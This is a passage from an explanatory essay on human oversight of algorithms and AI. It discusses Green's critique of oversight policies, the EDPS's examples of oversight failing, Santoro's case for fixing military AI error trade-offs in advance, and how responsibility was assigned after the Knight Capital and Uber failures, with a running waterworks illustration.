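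Each accident also fits some of these thresholds better than others. Singapore's guidance would have required approval for the PocketOS deletion if somebody had classed deletion as irreversible. It would not have covered Knight's individual trades, though their number was unusual. A rule like Article 22 suits Robodebt, because a debt notice has serious consequences for the person who receives it. But an agency could have argued that the rule didn't apply, since staff were supposed to review the notices. The most useful trigger for the Hugging Face attack would have been unusual behaviour by the agents as a group, which somebody would have had to define in advance and watch for.

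### When people can't do what the rules require

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do most of the oversight these policies call for. He thinks the policies may therefore do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. A government agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. If the algorithm then makes a serious mistake, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official.

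The EDPS likewise warns that organisations may use human oversight to justify deploying defective systems, and may test them less thoroughly because they expect people to catch the errors. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

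Better working conditions might have helped the Polish advisers, but other failures are harder to fix. In one experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were also susceptible. In another, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

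The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate mistaken assumptions about oversight, so they don't show how often oversight fails. People working with AI can do well, as the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial did. The criticism applies most strongly to laws that require a person to be present but don't require evidence that the person can find the system's mistakes.

Green proposes that agencies supply this evidence before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that people could oversee it as planned. The public could then review and approve the case. At the waterworks, the town might plant faults in a hundred trial maintenance plans and count how many the engineers found. If they found only ten, the town couldn't rely on their signatures as a safeguard.

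### Making the judgement beforehand

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that people should exercise most of their judgement before a military AI system acts. He thinks last-minute human control is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because soldiers in combat are under stress and have little time and incomplete information.

In Santoro's main example, soldiers have a report of a threat involving a white van, and they see a van like it. They might judge it by how it moves or how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if such clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers could in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he sees little reason to trust a soldier's intuition under pressure.

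Any method of judging the van will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes mistake civilians for one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Santoro wants military and political leaders to choose the balance between these errors in advance and build it into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a change in its pattern of engagements, instead of approving each target.

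The waterworks would face a similar choice if its AI could shut off a district's supply whenever a sensor suggested contamination. Suppose that, over a period with ten real contaminations, a cautious setting would catch nine but cause 50 needless shut-offs, while a more relaxed setting would catch six and cause five. The cautious setting catches three more contaminations but causes 45 more needless shut-offs, so it is better if missing a contamination is more than 15 times as bad as a needless shut-off. The town council can debate that figure for weeks, far longer than an operator would have during an alarm.

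One objection is that combat is too varied for designers to anticipate. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single person under pressure is unlikely to do better. That is a fair point about speed and stress, but it doesn't establish that the model would do better, and Santoro offers no measurements comparing the two. Someone at the scene may notice a fact that no sensor recorded, such as children getting into the van. Sometimes the best response to an unfamiliar situation is to wait, and a person might be more willing to do that.

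His proposal is compatible with current US policy. By his account, Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's rule on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify whether people must exercise that judgment when they design a weapon, when they deploy it or when it fires.

### Who answers for a failure

Moving judgement to the design stage can make it harder to say who is responsible. A commander who orders an attack on the wrong building can face punishment. If a system picks the building, responsibility might lie with the engineer who designed it, the official who bought it or the leader who approved its use. Santoro replies that all of them can be responsible to different degrees, because military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would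 bear more responsibility than one who had followed every procedure.

Supporters of oversight requirements can similarly reply to Green that, even if a person can't catch every mistake, the duty at least settles in advance who is responsible for them. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation that gave the job to an untrained clerk would break the law even if the clerk made no mistakes.

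The market access rule requires the chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply with it. After the accident, the SEC could base its case on missing controls, inadequate reviews and a defective certificate, without having to prove that anyone at Knight had intended harm. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, and it also had to pay for an independent review of its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

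The duty hadn't prevented the accident. Knight's chief executive had signed the certificate five months earlier, after receiving a report certified by eight senior employees. In it, he stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and he didn't notice the error. He and the eight employees believed that the firm was following the rule. In its reviews, Knight had never considered what would happen if the trading software malfunctioned.

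Assigning responsibility can also put it on the wrong person. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber hadn't done enough to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. She was at fault, but she couldn't have redesigned the system, which relied on her to stay alert for hours with little to do.

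A duty is more likely to prevent harm if it falls on someone who can change the system or the conditions in which people oversee it. Knight's chief executive could have paid for automatic limits and a second check on new software. At the waterworks, that person would be the manager who decides how many valves the AI may move in an hour and how many operators watch it.
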